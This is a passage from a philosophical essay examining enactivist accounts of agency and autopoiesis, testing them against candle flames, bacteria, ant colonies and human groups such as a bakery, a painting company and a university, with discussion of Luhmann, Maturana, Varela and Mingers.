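But the same premises seem true of a candle flame. Its burning has to vaporise enough wax, and it may fail to. If it fails, the flame goes out. This shows what the flame needs in order to persist, but not that it ought to persist or that anything has gone wrong when it doesn't. *On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) raises a similar objection using autocatalysis, in which the product of a chemical reaction speeds up that same reaction. Such processes are not alive, but the paper argues that they have the features by which theories of autopoiesis define self-production.

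López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, also think that persistence and recovery from disturbance are not enough for agency. They point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable or recurrent behaviour, and they cite Barandiaran and colleagues as a recent example of the approach they criticise. This seems unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues' 2009 definition as a whole. A thermostat does not meet it because regulating the room's temperature does not produce or maintain the thermostat. A flame does not meet it either, unless someone can show that it modulates its surroundings adaptively. López-Díaz and Gershenson reserve the word "agency" for systems that can also anticipate possible futures and adjust their interactions with the environment accordingly.

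But even if adaptivity gives the right result for the flame, it doesn't repair the argument. Suppose the heat of a candle flame somehow produced and powered a shield that moved into place whenever a draught threatened the flame. The flame would last longer, and we could say which draughts were dangerous to it, but it still wouldn't be obvious that its lasting was good for the flame or for anyone else.

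An enactivist could reply that the argument concerns only a modest kind of norm, a standard fixed by the bacterium's own organisation, by which its activity can succeed or fail. Such a standard doesn't imply that the bacterium's survival is good in general or that anyone should promote it. This limited claim seems right, and being meaning-productive in Tomczyk's sense depends on the source of the standard.

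It is less clear whether such a standard should be called a "value". One answer, which Cummins traces to Jonas and Thompson, is that we recognise striving in other living things because we know it from our own case. Cummins sees some merit in this, and says that when we call a system an agent we side with it and express some empathy for it. This may well describe how people come to see a bacterium as having something at stake, but it makes the attribution depend partly on us. One of the main reasons for looking at the bacterium's organisation was to avoid that dependence.

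The definition also doesn't account well for failed actions. Suppose a bacterium swims towards a chemical that it can't digest but that triggers its sugar sensor. On the 2009 definition, a change is adaptive only if it contributes to maintaining some of the system's processes. This movement doesn't, so the definition, read literally, implies that the bacterium isn't acting. Yet the normativity condition was supposed to allow for failure. The obvious repair is to count a movement as adaptive if movements of that kind usually help. Tomczyk accepts something similar when she says that an action must in principle aim at the agent's existence and development, though it may fail to promote them. But she doubts that we can always distinguish a failed action from a dysfunctional movement, such as a tremor.

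In Barandiaran and colleagues' account, norms arise from the way a whole network of processes is organised, and it is hard to see how the system could be sensitive to something so diffuse. They leave open whether a reflex that protects an animal, but works independently of the rest of its body, is the animal's action.

### Values beyond survival

Even if the need to persist gives a system norms of its own, most of what people value looks very different from staying alive. People go to the cinema, vote and play tennis, and some give up their lives for a cause. Among simpler animals, Pacific salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. *What is Agency?* (Virenque and Mossio, 2023), which is sympathetic to the autonomy view, includes the relation between agency and evolution among the challenges the view faces.

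Barrett, in *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, argues that enactive norms, as enactivists explicitly define them, are purely proscriptive. They count against states that threaten the system's viability but do not rank the states compatible with it, so as long as an organism is safe, nothing is better for it than anything else. Barrett doubts that such a theory can account for creativity, enjoyment, or growth that is more than accidental. On his reading of Di Paolo, an adaptive system aims only to restore itself after a disturbance, and any improvement that results is accidental.

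Adaptivity partly answers this objection, because it lets a system respond before it reaches the limit of what it can survive. Barandiaran and colleagues add that the threat need not be direct, since a tension or imbalance may provoke a response that prevents a more serious danger later. This explains why a well-fed animal might store food, but not why people do things with no apparent bearing on survival, such as learning the violin.

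Their main answer is that what has to persist need not be a living body. They allow an autonomous network to consist of patterns of brain activity, social habits, or sensorimotor loops, in which movement and perception guide each other. They leave collective agency for later work. According to Tomczyk, Barandiaran has since argued that a theory limited to material self-production misses these other levels of autonomy.

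Suppose a woman walks by a river every morning. Each walk makes her a little fitter, which makes the next one easier. Walking early also leads her to go to bed early, which helps her wake in time to walk. Because these habits support each other, the pattern has a rough kind of operational closure. It is also precarious, since it may fade if she stops for a few months. A week of storms threatens the pattern but not her life, and if she buys a raincoat, she is protecting the pattern rather than her metabolism. A set of habits could therefore have norms that have little to do with survival. Its norms could even conflict with survival, since a smoker's habit may sustain itself while harming the body.

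However, if one person contains several self-sustaining patterns, each with its own norms, the theory needs to say which of those norms are the person's. A smoker who wants to quit would not say that continuing the habit is one of her values, even if the habit sustains itself very well.

The appeal to habits also doesn't fully meet Barrett's objection. He agrees that positing several autonomous "selves" within an organism makes the theory much richer, but each of these selves still has its own persistence as its basic value. The river walker's habit gives her a reason to avoid whatever would end it, but no reason to prefer a beautiful route to a dull one that would keep the habit going equally well. So the enactive account is better at explaining how a system could have several values of its own than how it could want to improve.

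### Where the observer draws the line

Cummins's best-known objection concerns the kitten. If we take the kitten as the system, its mother belongs to the environment and the movement comes from outside. If we instead take the whole family of cats as the system, the movement comes from within and keeps a member of the family warm, so the family appears to meet all three conditions. Cummins argues that whether the family counts as an agent depends on how an observer frames the case, and that nothing in the scene determines which frame to use; he does not claim that the family really is one. He adds that we have no decisive test for separating goals that a system generates from goals that someone has imposed on it.

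Tomczyk largely accepts this, but denies that it shows Barandiaran and colleagues are wrong about the kitten. She holds that researchers with different purposes can pick out different systems, some of which overlap. In her view, an observer examines how a system really works but has considerable freedom to decide which processes to include. She even describes autonomy as something that the system's mechanism, its environment and its observers construct together.

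That may concede too much, because choosing to examine the family is not enough to make it an autonomous system. Under the 2009 definition, processes belong together only if each depends on another process in the network and enables another. The kitten depends on its mother for warmth and milk, but her metabolism does not depend on the kitten, and she would go on living if the litter died. By this test, her metabolism is part of the kitten's environment, just as the sugar supply is part of the bacterium's. Cummins says in a footnote that a mother and her kittens may be a poor candidate for autonomy, though he thinks his general observation about framing still stands.

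There may still be a smaller loop within the family. Suckling keeps the mother producing milk, the milk keeps the kittens alive, and living kittens suckle. Each process would eventually stop without the others. If this loop is an autonomous system, a mother who pulls a cold kitten towards her may be helping to maintain it, and the movement would come from inside it. Cummins's verdict might then be correct. But the reason would be a fact about which processes sustain each other, and an observer could discover that fact or get it wrong. Several overlapping systems may exist at once, and a researcher can choose which to study without creating any of them.

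The observer's choice of timescale is harder to eliminate, because the definition states that an isolated process would tend to run down but doesn't specify how soon. The mother cat does not need her kittens over a single afternoon, but over thirty years there will be no cats unless some of them have kittens. Cummins argues more generally that changing the timescale or detail of an observation can change which systems look autonomous. Barandiaran and colleagues hoped for a definition that would separate an agent from its environment and identify its norms, and that a researcher could apply almost automatically to a model with unlabelled variables. They admit that theirs is not yet complete.

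## Can a group produce and maintain itself?

Maturana and Varela, the biologists who devised the idea of autopoiesis, never agreed on whether it also describes societies. In *Autopoiesis and Cognition* (1980), they ask whether human societies are biological systems, admit that they disagree, and put off the discussion. Maturana explains in the introduction that they dropped a planned appendix on social and ethical questions because they could not agree on its contents.

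The question also had political implications. People had used Darwin's theory to justify subordinating individuals to the species or the state. Maturana and Varela reply that there are no biological phenomena without individual organisms, so biology cannot show that individuals are dispensable. But if a society were itself an organism and its citizens were its cells, biology might again seem to justify subordinating them to it.

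### What the theory's founders thought

Maturana and Varela's book does contain a test for larger systems. Living things can combine into a bigger living thing, as cells did when multicellular organisms evolved. An animal's cells still produce themselves, but in a way that is subordinate to keeping the animal going. Other combinations only look autopoietic. A chess club in a sense depends on its members' self-production, because it would end if they all died. But they are a chess club because they meet and play, and these activities do not produce the members. Maturana and Varela say that an observer who calls such a system autopoietic is mistaken, because the self-production belongs to the members.

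The British cybernetician Stafford Beer, who wrote a preface to the book, disagreed. He read it once solely to check human institutions against its criteria and concluded that every cohesive institution meets them. His examples include firms, universities, hospitals and whole countries. He argued that they survive, and that they may change their entire appearance and apparent purpose in doing so. He accepted that this would make them alive, though he admitted it sounds odd.

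To show that a hospital is autopoietic, Beer would have to show that it produces its own components. Showing that it outlasts its staff is not enough, because a river also remains the same river while its water changes, and it does not make its water. The idea's appeal to Beer is still easy to understand. Mingers observes in *Autopoietic Organizations and Social Systems* that organisations seem to keep their identity while their components turn over, which is what autopoiesis explains in organisms.

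In the book's introduction, Maturana gives his own definition of a social system. It is a group of living systems that interact as they keep themselves alive, and whose interactions form the surroundings in which they do so. A family is an example. The definition does not require the group to produce its members or its boundary, so a social system in this sense need not be autopoietic.

A group that does not produce its members may still maintain itself. Children who grow up in a society acquire the habits that fit it, and acting on those habits keeps the society as it is. Maturana thinks that societies therefore drift towards totalitarianism unless people choose otherwise, because the process stabilises whatever holds the society together, whether or not it is good for anyone. He offers no historical evidence for this, and it is probably too strong as a general law. But his account shows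 how a group could persist in a form that serves none of its members.

Maturana's definition has the strange consequence that most of a firm's employees might not be members of it. He says that if someone's relations with a group do not involve their own self-maintenance in the right way, the group is using them and they are not a member. Whitaker (1995), in *The Observer #10*, a newsletter on autopoiesis, quotes another paper in which Maturana applies this to wage labour. Maturana says there that a worker in a capitalist economy who has to accept terms that an equal would refuse works *for* the productive society without belonging to it.

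Varela was more sceptical about extending autopoiesis to societies. According to Whitaker, he regarded applying it to human institutions as a category mistake, and found it "very farfetched" to describe social interactions as the production of components. He also pointed out that animal societies have nothing like a cell's membrane. But he allowed that they might be autonomous in his broader sense, which requires only that the interactions regenerate the network of interactions. The network doesn't have to produce the things that interact, as it does in an autopoietic system.

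By 1987, when they published *The Tree of Knowledge*, Maturana and Varela had reached a sort of compromise. They described societies as similar to organisms, with two differences. Human societies exist in language as well as in physical space, and they give their components as much autonomy as possible, while organisms give theirs as little as possible.

### Mingers's objections

The systems theorist John Mingers has argued against social autopoiesis for decades. In *The Problems of Social Autopoiesis* (1992), he replied to Zeleny and Hufford, who had applied the concept to biological, chemical and social systems. Tomczyk sets out Mingers's later objections, which concern components and boundaries.

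A group does not produce its members the way a cell produces its molecules. A bakery's employees exist because their parents had and raised them, and they stay alive by eating and breathing. These processes are not part of the bakery. The members also do not seem able to form a boundary, since they can decide to join or leave and can belong to several groups at once, as a baker who sings in a choir does.

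The objection that members can leave is the weakest of these. Molecules constantly enter and leave a cell, so turnover is compatible with autopoiesis. Unlike people, molecules don't choose to leave, but removing that choice would not make a group autopoietic, because an army doesn't produce its own soldiers by stopping them from leaving. Multiple membership is a better objection, because it shows that a group's boundary cannot simply run around its members' bodies. Maturana himself took it for granted that one person can belong to a family, a club, an army and a nation.

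The objection about production is the serious one. A bakery that teaches school-leavers to bake does not produce bakers in the way a cell produces enzymes, because training changes a person who already exists, whereas the cell builds an enzyme that was not there before. The German sociologist Peter Hejl, whose work Whitaker summarises, also denies that social systems produce their components, and adds that existing components generate the new ones. This addition does little to distinguish social systems from cells, where particular molecules also make other molecules. The important difference is whether the process depends on the rest of the network. An ant's birth depends on its colony, where workers feed the larvae that hatch from the queen's eggs, while a baker's birth does not depend on the bakery. So Mingers's objection is much stronger against firms, clubs and universities than against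 ant colonies, although Varela's point about the missing membrane applies to both.

Any defence of social autopoiesis therefore has to say what a group's components are. *Social Autopoiesis?* (2014) makes a similar demand. It tests whether a system is autopoietic using six rules proposed by Varela, Maturana and Ricardo Uribe, and holds that self-organisation, a boundary and some autonomous behaviour are not enough to pass. A rigorous assessment has to look inside the boundary at how the components produce themselves, where they are, and when they interact.

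### Luhmann's answer

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann accepted that groups do not produce people, and concluded that people are not components of groups. *Extracts from Luhmann*, a reader's notes, quotes him as saying that the elements of a social system are communications. A network of communications produces them, and they cannot exist outside such a network.

A communication in Luhmann's sense combines information, utterance and understanding. Suppose a baker shouts that a tray is hot. The information is that the tray is hot, the utterance is the shout, and understanding occurs when a colleague takes the shout as a warning about the tray. If nobody hears the shout, no communication has occurred. If the colleague thinks the warning is about the oven, communication has still occurred, because Luhmann counts misunderstanding as a kind of understanding. If the colleague replies, the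 reply is a further communication and shows how he understood the first.

People belong to the system's environment. Salem, in *Niklas Luhmann, Observing Systems and Social Critique*, quotes Luhmann as saying that society consists "merely of communications", while bodies and conscious experiences lie outside it. Luhmann also separates communication from action. Someone kneading dough alone is acting, but the kneading is part of a social system only if it becomes a topic of communication.

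In organisations, the communications that matter most to Luhmann are decisions. Imagine how the bakery might come to open a second shop:

1. In January the board votes to open the shop.
2. In February, since the shop will need a manager, the board appoints Anna.
3. In March Anna signs a lease, using the authority that her appointment gave her.
4. In April the head baker orders a second oven, because the lease starts in June.
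5. In May the board postpones a pay rise to meet the payments on the oven.

Each decision is a premise of the next. The information in the January decision is that the bakery will open a second shop instead of, say, enlarging the first. The utterance is the vote recorded in the minutes. The understanding comes in February, when the board discusses who should manage the shop and treats the decision to open it as settled. If everyone had ignored the minutes, the vote would not have led to any further decisions. When Anna tells the landlord "we'll take it" in March, she commits the firm because of an earlier decision, whereas in January she would only have been expressing an opinion.

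Things outside the chain affect it only when someone communicates about them. If the price of flour doubles, this doesn't affect the bakery's decisions until somebody reports it. Anna's doubts about the location don't affect them either unless she voices them. Tomczyk explains that, on Luhmann's view, a social system can communicate *about* its environment but not *with* it. Whitaker reports that Luhmann similarly called law normatively closed but cognitively open. A court can learn of a flood from outside the law, but only the law determines whether the flood excuses a breach of contract.

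This seems to answer all of Mingers's objections. The bakery's components are decisions, and earlier decisions lead to later ones, so the bakery does not have to produce Anna. It doesn't matter that she can resign, or that she also sings in a choir, because neither the bakery nor the choir contains her. The boundary separates communications that connect with the bakery's decisions from those that do not. When Anna complains about the lease to her husband, her complaint is part of the family's conversation and not part of the firm.

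### Can communications produce anything?

Mingers replies that Luhmann does not sufficiently explain where communications come from, or how they arise from interactions between people. After the January meeting, the minutes sit in a file. Somebody has to remember the vote, realise that a shop needs a manager, think of Anna and propose her. If every director forgets the plan, there will be no February decision, even though the minutes are still on file.

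Luhmann could reply that a system may depend on something without containing it. He mentions in the *Extracts* that human life requires the narrow range of temperatures at which water is liquid. That temperature range is not part of a person. Perhaps the bakery likewise depends on its directors' minds without containing them.

But the comparison with temperature does not work very well. A suitable temperature allows the body's chemistry to continue, but the body's own molecules carry out the reactions. In the bakery, the directors turn one decision into the next, so they seem more like enzymes, which are inside the cell, than like temperature. Any particular director can be replaced, but so can any particular enzyme molecule, so being replaceable does not put the directors outside the organisation.

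A better reply is that people produce only sounds and marks on paper, and that the network turns some of these into decisions. Anna's signature commits the bakery because the board appointed her, and the board could appoint her because earlier rules allowed it to. We could not learn that she had signed on the bakery's behalf just by studying her hand or her brain, however closely. This seems right, and is a good reason not to describe organisations only in terms of what goes on in individual minds.

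Luhmann has shown that earlier decisions make later ones possible and give them their meaning. This doesn't show that earlier decisions produce later ones without people being part of the process, which he also needs to claim. In chess, moving a piece of wood counts as a move only because of the rules and the earlier moves, which also determine what the players may do next. But the players still have to move the pieces.

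Someone might try to rescue the theory by treating communications as the components and people as their producers. Maturana and Varela support this in one sentence of their book, where they say that when living things together generate an autopoietic system, the components it produces need not be those living things. So Mingers cannot refute social autopoiesis just by pointing out that groups do not produce people. However, Maturana and Varela also require the components to generate the relations that produce them. If people are part of the producing network, it relies on components it does not produce, and if they are outside it, the network does not do its own producing. Luhmann put people outside the network, and Mingers objects to that choice.

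Luhmann could also say that he never meant autopoiesis in the biologists' sense. *Luhmann's Autopoietic Social System*, a hostile essay, agrees that he used the word for a very different concept of his own, and adds that nobody can observe or test such a system. That objection goes too far, because an auditor could go through the bakery's minutes and trace which decisions relied on which. It is harder to think of an observation that would show that the January decision produced the February one, rather than that the directors produced it with the January one in mind.

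A new concept would also need its own supporting arguments. A cell's need for sugar seems to be the cell's own because the cell falls apart without it. If a chain of decisions is self-producing only in a looser sense, we cannot assume that anything is good or bad for the chain. Luhmann does describe well how an organisation's past decisions constrain its later ones, sometimes in ways that nobody involved planned. List and Pettit's political party was similarly constrained by its earlier votes on tax and defence. Neither case shows that an organisation can draw the consequences of its decisions without people.

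### Members who can see the whole

In *Organizations as self-organizing and sustaining systems*, Chris Goldspink and Robert Kay bring people back into the theory by treating individual human beings as autopoietic. They combine autopoiesis with the study of complex systems, in which simple interactions between many parts can produce patterns in the whole. On their account, the organisation emerges from people's interactions, and dynamical systems theory, which studies how a system's state changes over time, describes the patterns people form together.

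Suppose the bakery tends to sell out of bread before lunch. The bakers start early, customers learn to come early, and the shop is quiet by one o'clock, so the manager sends staff home and bakes nothing for the afternoon. Each person adjusted to what the others were doing, and nobody decided that the bakery should be a morning business. The pattern may return after a small disturbance, such as a week of late deliveries.

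Unlike the birds in a flock or the cells in a mass, the members of such a group can talk about the pattern. An assistant can say that the shop always sells out by noon, and the staff can then decide to bake again at eleven. Kay and Goldspink (2010), in *Autopoiesis*, describe organisations as a particular class of complex system because they consist of reflexive human agents, and argue that this affects what organisations can do. Tomczyk makes the same contrast with biological systems, whose parts do not know the state of the whole. She concludes that a group's unity can depend on relations that its members create, maintain and control through language, and that this makes the group operationally closed.

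This account avoids Luhmann's difficulty, because people produce the communications. It also makes a weaker claim, since only the members are autopoietic. But a group can be emergent and reflexive without sustaining itself. A traffic jam also emerges from interactions between living people, and when drivers hear about it on the radio, they take other roads and the jam disappears. Similarly, employees who learn that the bakery is losing money may work harder to save it or look for other jobs. Maturana made a related point when he called an observer "always" potentially antisocial, because someone who can view a society as if from outside can stop behaving in ways that confirm it.

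A group might therefore maintain itself or fall apart through reflexive language. To tell which is happening, we have to ask whether the members' activities sustain the arrangements that make those activities possible.

### Closure without self-production

Varela's broader notion of autonomy was meant to capture this question, and a firm can pass the test without producing people, because operational closure is a relation between processes. A baker staying alive is one process, and the bakery contributes little to it beyond the wages that buy her food, which she could earn elsewhere. Her coming to work at four in the morning to make the bakery's bread is another. She does this work because the bakery pays her, and the bakery can pay her because she and the others do it.

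We therefore do not have to decide whether the baker as a whole is inside or outside the group. Her work can belong to the loop while her metabolism belongs to its environment. The loop also needs her muscles, her skills and her willingness to work, none of which it produces from scratch. This dependence would rule out autopoiesis in the strict sense, but closure allows for such outside support.

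Firms, universities and clubs are therefore not autopoietic in the strict sense. Mingers is right that they do not produce their members, and Luhmann's substitute components cannot do the producing by themselves. Such groups can still be operationally closed, though a heavily subsidised firm may not be. Operational closure is a much weaker property than autopoiesis, since even a candle flame seems to have it.

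Closure also answers only part of Mingers's question about boundaries. The customers' regular buying depends on the bread, and it pays the wages needed to make the bread. By the test applied to the baker's work, their buying is also part of the loop, although few people would call them members of the firm.

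## Which groups count as individuals, and which as agents?

If customers' buying is part of the loop that keeps a bakery going, the loop extends beyond the shop, and it becomes hard to say what the individual is. Individuality is also only the first of Barandiaran and colleagues' three conditions of agency, and a group must meet the other two, interactional asymmetry and normativity. Stapleton and Froese apply all three conditions, mainly to animals, while Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, applies the first to human groups.

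### Flocks, colonies and bodies

Stapleton and Froese use three terms for wholes with many parts. A multi-agent system consists of several interacting agents, whether or not the whole is an agent. A multi-agent agent is a whole that is an agent and whose parts are agents too. A multi-system agent is a whole that is an agent although its parts are not. By "collective agency" they mean a multi-agent agent, so the group has to meet the conditions as a whole while its members go on meeting them individually. (In their view, the programs that computer scientists call agents fail at both levels.)

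In 1987 Craig Reynolds simulated a flock by giving each bird three rules: avoid collisions, match your neighbours' velocity, and stay near the centre of the flock. The birds wheel and turn together although nobody programmed their route. Stapleton and Froese think such a flock may be an individual, because the pattern exists whether or not anyone is watching. The flock does not produce its own birds, but only autopoiesis requires that. They also find it plausible that the flock moves itself, since its surroundings disturb its course without fully determining it. But it has no needs that could be more or less well met, because the flock simply exists as long as the birds follow the three rules. To respond to a threat, it would have to change how its members interact, but those interactions consist only of the three rules, so changing them would end the flock.

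This verdict seems correct for Reynolds's simulated flock, but the argument for it leaves something out. A flock can be tight or straggling while every bird follows the same rules, so it can be closer to or further from breaking up, and the third rule pulls stragglers back. However, that rule operates all the time, like the burning of a flame. Adaptivity requires something that detects when the flock is thinning and switches on a remedy, and the simulation has nothing that does this. The verdict may not hold for living starlings, whose behaviour may involve more than three rules.

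Ant colonies are Stapleton and Froese's best candidate. The ants have bodies specialised for different jobs and cannot survive alone. Chemical markers distinguish one colony's members from another's, guards keep intruders out, and the colony raises new ants to do particular work. A colony also has properties that no single ant has, such as its food supply and the temperature of the nest. These properties affect the ants' behaviour, which in turn keeps the properties within the range that the colony can survive.

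An experiment on the ant *Temnothorax albipennis* supports this picture. O'Shea-Wheller, Sendova-Franks and Franks (2015), in *Differentiated Anti-Predation Responses in a Superorganism*, imitated predator attacks on colonies that were looking for a new home. When they removed ants from inside the nest, the colony evacuated it, but when they removed ants from the edge of the area being scouted, the colony withdrew into the nest. The colony's response therefore depended on where the danger was, whereas Reynolds's flock could not vary its response in this way.

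A coordinated response does not show that anything regulates the colony as a whole. *Revising the Superorganism* (Canciani, Arnellos and Moreno, 2019) reports that most researchers think local interactions can explain even the most complex colonies. In some species of the ant genus *Pheidole*, soldiers give off a chemical that stops larvae from becoming soldiers, so when there are too many soldiers, fewer larvae become soldiers and the balance returns within a few generations of workers. Robots with a few fixed rules have also clustered one of two kinds of frisbee, rather as some ants sort their brood. Canciani and colleagues argue that honey bees also have a higher level of organisation that controls these local processes, and that such control would justify calling a colony an individual.

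The enactive definition may not require this second level. The soldiers' chemical already registers an imbalance in the ratio of soldiers to workers and corrects it, and that ratio is not a property of any single ant. Stapleton and Froese have a different reservation, that a colony is unified only in its behaviour. It moves to a new nest only in the sense that every ant walks there. They therefore place it between a flock and an animal's body, whose parts form one material structure.

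The body raises the opposite doubt. It is plainly an agent, but its cells may be too subordinate to be agents themselves. Each cell produces itself, as a bacterium does. Yet the body limits how the cell behaves and can even make it destroy itself, which conflicts with the most basic need of a living thing. Stapleton and Froese ask whether the body has in effect taken away its cells' agency, which would make it a multi-system agent. They also suggest a reply: a cell never deals with the body as a whole, only with its own tiny surroundings inside it. Those surroundings restrict what the cell can do, but the cell still acts for itself, just as a mouse in a small cage still does its own walking. Stapleton and Froese leave the question open.

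### Agency by degrees

Stapleton and Froese conclude that agency varies by degree along three dimensions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity. It can vary separately in a group and in its members, and it also varies over time. A bacterium alternates between swimming and drifting, and a lizard that plays dead lets a cat control their interaction until the cat gets bored. Whether we judge something to be an agent also depends on the timescale at which we watch it. Few people think of plants as acting, but speeded-up film shows them climbing and strangling one another.

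The examples about time show less than Stapleton and Froese suggest. Playing dead saves the lizard, so it seems to be acting by keeping still. A drifting bacterium has an ability it isn't currently using, which is different from having less of that ability. The comparison between groups is better evidence that individuality comes in degrees. A flock has no clear edge, a colony has chemical markers and guards, and a body has a continuous physical structure. If individuality can vary in this way, "Is a firm an agent?" may not have a yes-or-no answer.

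Stapleton and Froese say much less about human institutions. They observe that the law treats some of them as individuals, and that a newly founded country deals with other countries and has norms of its own. They think such institutions may meet the conditions. Legal standing does little to support this, because a court that recognises a company draws its boundary from outside, much as an office worker decides what belongs to a workplace. They also cite Steiner and Stewart's *From autonomy to heteronomy (and back)* (2009) for the point that individuals encounter social norms as heteronomous, that is, set from outside. A norm could therefore arise within a state and still come from outside each of its citizens.

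Stapleton and Froese think it fortunate that societies are not organisms. They repeat Di Paolo's warning that giving a society's institutions the kind of power an organism has over its parts would greatly reduce people's liberty. Di Paolo (2010), in *Overcoming Autopoiesis*, quotes G. K. Chesterton's joke: "Because every man is a biped, fifty men are not a centipede." Chesterton's point was that doctors may disagree about a patient's illness but know what health they want to restore, whereas people arguing about a society's ills disagree about what a healthy society would be. An enactivist could answer that a state needs certain conditions to survive, whatever anyone thinks of them. That answer makes the warning more pressing, since meeting those conditions might be bad for the people who live there.

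Di Paolo (2008) also objects to practices that treat people as replaceable components. But being replaceable can increase a person's freedom as well as reduce it. If a bakery trains a second person to run the ovens, it can more easily survive a resignation, and the first baker can leave without ruining everyone else. She has less bargaining power while she stays, however. So a firm can become more robust without making it harder for its members to leave, although each of them may then matter less to what it does.

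### A house, a human chain and a university

Lewis-Martin uses Di Paolo and Thompson's (2012) enactive definition of autonomy and counts a group as an individual if it is operationally closed and precarious. He applies this test to several human cases.

In Tuomela's example, John and Jane agree to paint their house together. If John is injured, Jane can carry on painting, so her work does not depend on his, and Lewis-Martin concludes that the pair is not operationally closed. They would depend on each other if they started a house-painting company in which John found jobs, gave quotes and arranged dates while Jane painted. If John stopped, Jane would have nothing to paint, and if Jane stopped, nobody would pay them, so the company would fail unless it replaced whoever had stopped. Lewis-Martin thinks the company could be a group agent, with an impetus towards profit that would continue if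 other people took over both jobs.

Lewis-Martin borrows his next case from List and Pettit. Some people on a beach form a human chain to get a lifebelt safely to a struggling swimmer. List and Pettit deny that the chain is an agent, because it has no single system of belief and desire from which we could predict its later behaviour. Lewis-Martin disagrees. He regards the chain as closed and precarious, because if someone in the middle gives way, it breaks and half its members are in danger. The chain disbands once the swimmer is safe, but he thinks an agent may be short-lived.

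A university is an easier case, because he, List and Pettit agree about it. Academics cannot do their jobs without administrators, managers and students, and each of these groups depends on the others. He argues that if one of their activities stopped, the whole university would begin to run down.

The table gives his verdict on whether each group is an agent, along with the verdicts he attributes to the other philosophers. A dash means he reports no verdict.

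| Group | Lewis-Martin | List and Pettit | Tuomela |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Jane painting their house | no | no | yes |
| John and Jane's painting company | yes, if closed and precarious | — | — |
| The human chain | yes | no | yes |
| A university | yes | yes | — |

The different verdicts on the house and the chain are hard to justify. Lewis-Martin writes in his abstract that an autonomous system will "run down or fail if any of these constituent processes cease". But he accepts that if one rescuer refuses to take part, the chain may just be shorter and the job harder. Likewise, the house takes longer to paint without John.

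The chain seems to pass the test, and the painters seem to fail it, because Lewis-Martin describes the chain members' activities as joint and the painters' as separate. The process survives John's injury if it is described as painting, but not if it is described as painting the house with John. Lewis-Martin could reply that nobody can hold hands alone, but nobody can paint together alone either. The chain does differ physically, since a rescuer in deep water may depend on the grip of the people behind her. But the person standing on dry sand would be safe if everyone else let go, so much of the support runs in one direction.

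Lewis-Martin says that if John leaves the company and Jane takes over his tasks, the group agent disintegrates and only Jane remains. This is odd, because the quotes still lead to painting, the painting still brings in money, and the money still pays for the next job. By his definition, the same loop is running. He is surely right that one person is not a group, but that follows from the number of people and doesn't depend on closure.

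### Do group agents need minds?

Rovane thinks a group is united by a commitment to being rational. Lewis-Martin replies that agents don't need minds, since a plant turns its leaves towards the light and an amoeba pursues its own survival. He suspects Rovane of what Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa call the coupling-constitution fallacy, which is to infer that one process is part of another because the two are causally connected. Thinking and acting are closely connected in human beings, but it doesn't follow that thinking is part of agency.

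He then poses a dilemma for Rovane. If she means words like "belief" and "commitment" literally, her account requires mental capacities that groups almost certainly lack. If she means them metaphorically, we still need to know what they are metaphors for. List and Pettit, as functionalists, would reject the first half. Lewis-Martin says that beliefs people hold on a group's behalf are not the group's own, but he does not examine cases like the court that finds a defendant liable although most of its judges would not. The plant example also shows only that some agents lack minds. Rovane might be describing another kind of agent, one that can be argued with.

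Lewis-Martin thinks Tuomela greatly overestimates how much group members know and agree on when he requires them to accept their group's ethos. Lewis-Martin uses Hans Jonas's distinction between having a purpose and serving one. Someone can divide a task into pieces so small that the people doing them are "goal-blind", each knowing their own job but not what it is for. Fear of failure, financial need and pressure from colleagues may keep them working, and machines can take over some of the pieces. This is a good objection to requiring everyone's acceptance, but it leaves open whether somebody has to accept the overall purpose, as the person who divided up the task did in Jonas's example.

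Lewis-Martin also complains that Rovane cannot distinguish the people who carry out a political party's necessary tasks from a supporter who urges friends to vote for it. Closure is meant to distinguish them, but it may not, because the party's speeches and leaflets may inspire the supporter, and the votes she wins may help keep the party going. Her campaigning would then depend on the party's activities and help sustain them, just as the work of its paid staff does.

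### Where does a company end?

The supporter is an instance of a general difficulty, which we can see by mapping John and Jane's company.

| Process | What helps to sustain it | What it helps to sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting and booking | income, hiring | painting |
| Painting | booking, income, hiring | income |
| Income | painting | booking, painting, hiring |
| Hiring replacements | income | booking, painting |

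Each process in the table depends on another and supports another, so the company is operationally closed. The law that lets it sign contracts supports it from outside, as sunlight supports a plant in Lewis-Martin's comparison. Other outside factors, such as minimum-wage laws and the threat of a strike, limit what a company can do.

He puts customers outside too, comparing them to an organism's sources of food and water. The table leaves them out. According to *The Enactive Approach*, a scientist who draws such a map need only include the processes that she finds relevant or can discover. If she adds customers' orders, they fall inside the loop, like the bakery's regular trade, because they bring in income and depend partly on the company's advertising and its record of good work.

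Customers' orders to this company would stop if it closed, even though they want their houses painted whether or not John advertises and would hire someone else. Jane could also take her skills elsewhere, but her work for the company still counted as part of the loop. The treatment of students is also inconsistent. Lewis-Martin includes them among the people whose activities make up a university, although those who pay fees have much in common with customers. Even his example of automation makes the distinction between customers and staff less clear, because he says that a self-service checkout turns customers into their own cashiers.

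A defender of closure could accept that the loop extends beyond the company. In biology, the thesis *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) points out that some processes in a cell's closed network may take place across its membrane or even outside it. *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* (2019) likewise distinguishes an organism's network of processes from its physical body and argues that the network extends beyond the body. By analogy, employees and equipment might make up the company's body, while its network might also include the customers' orders.

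But this makes it harder to say what the company acts on. Interactional asymmetry concerns a system's effects on its coupling with its environment. An advertisement that wins new orders looks like a good example if customers' orders belong to the environment, but if they belong to the system, the advertisement is partly a way for the system to adjust itself. So we have to settle the first condition before we can apply the second. The network may also keep growing, since the local paint shop could depend on the company's purchases, and the shop's other customers could depend on the shop.

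Some writers would give up the search for a boundary of this kind. Cowley and Gahrn-Andersen (2015), in *Deflating Autonomy*, deny that even individual humans are organisationally closed, because people depend on languages, artefacts and institutions to deal with the world. Dengsø and Kirchhoff (2024), in *Beyond Individual-Centred 4E Cognition*, propose replacing the autonomy of individual organisms with sympoiesis, an idea from ecology that gives priority to relations spread across living systems. Their proposal fits the painting company's dependence on its customers quite well, but it is less help in deciding whether the company, as distinct from everything it deals with, is an agent.

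### From an individual to an agent

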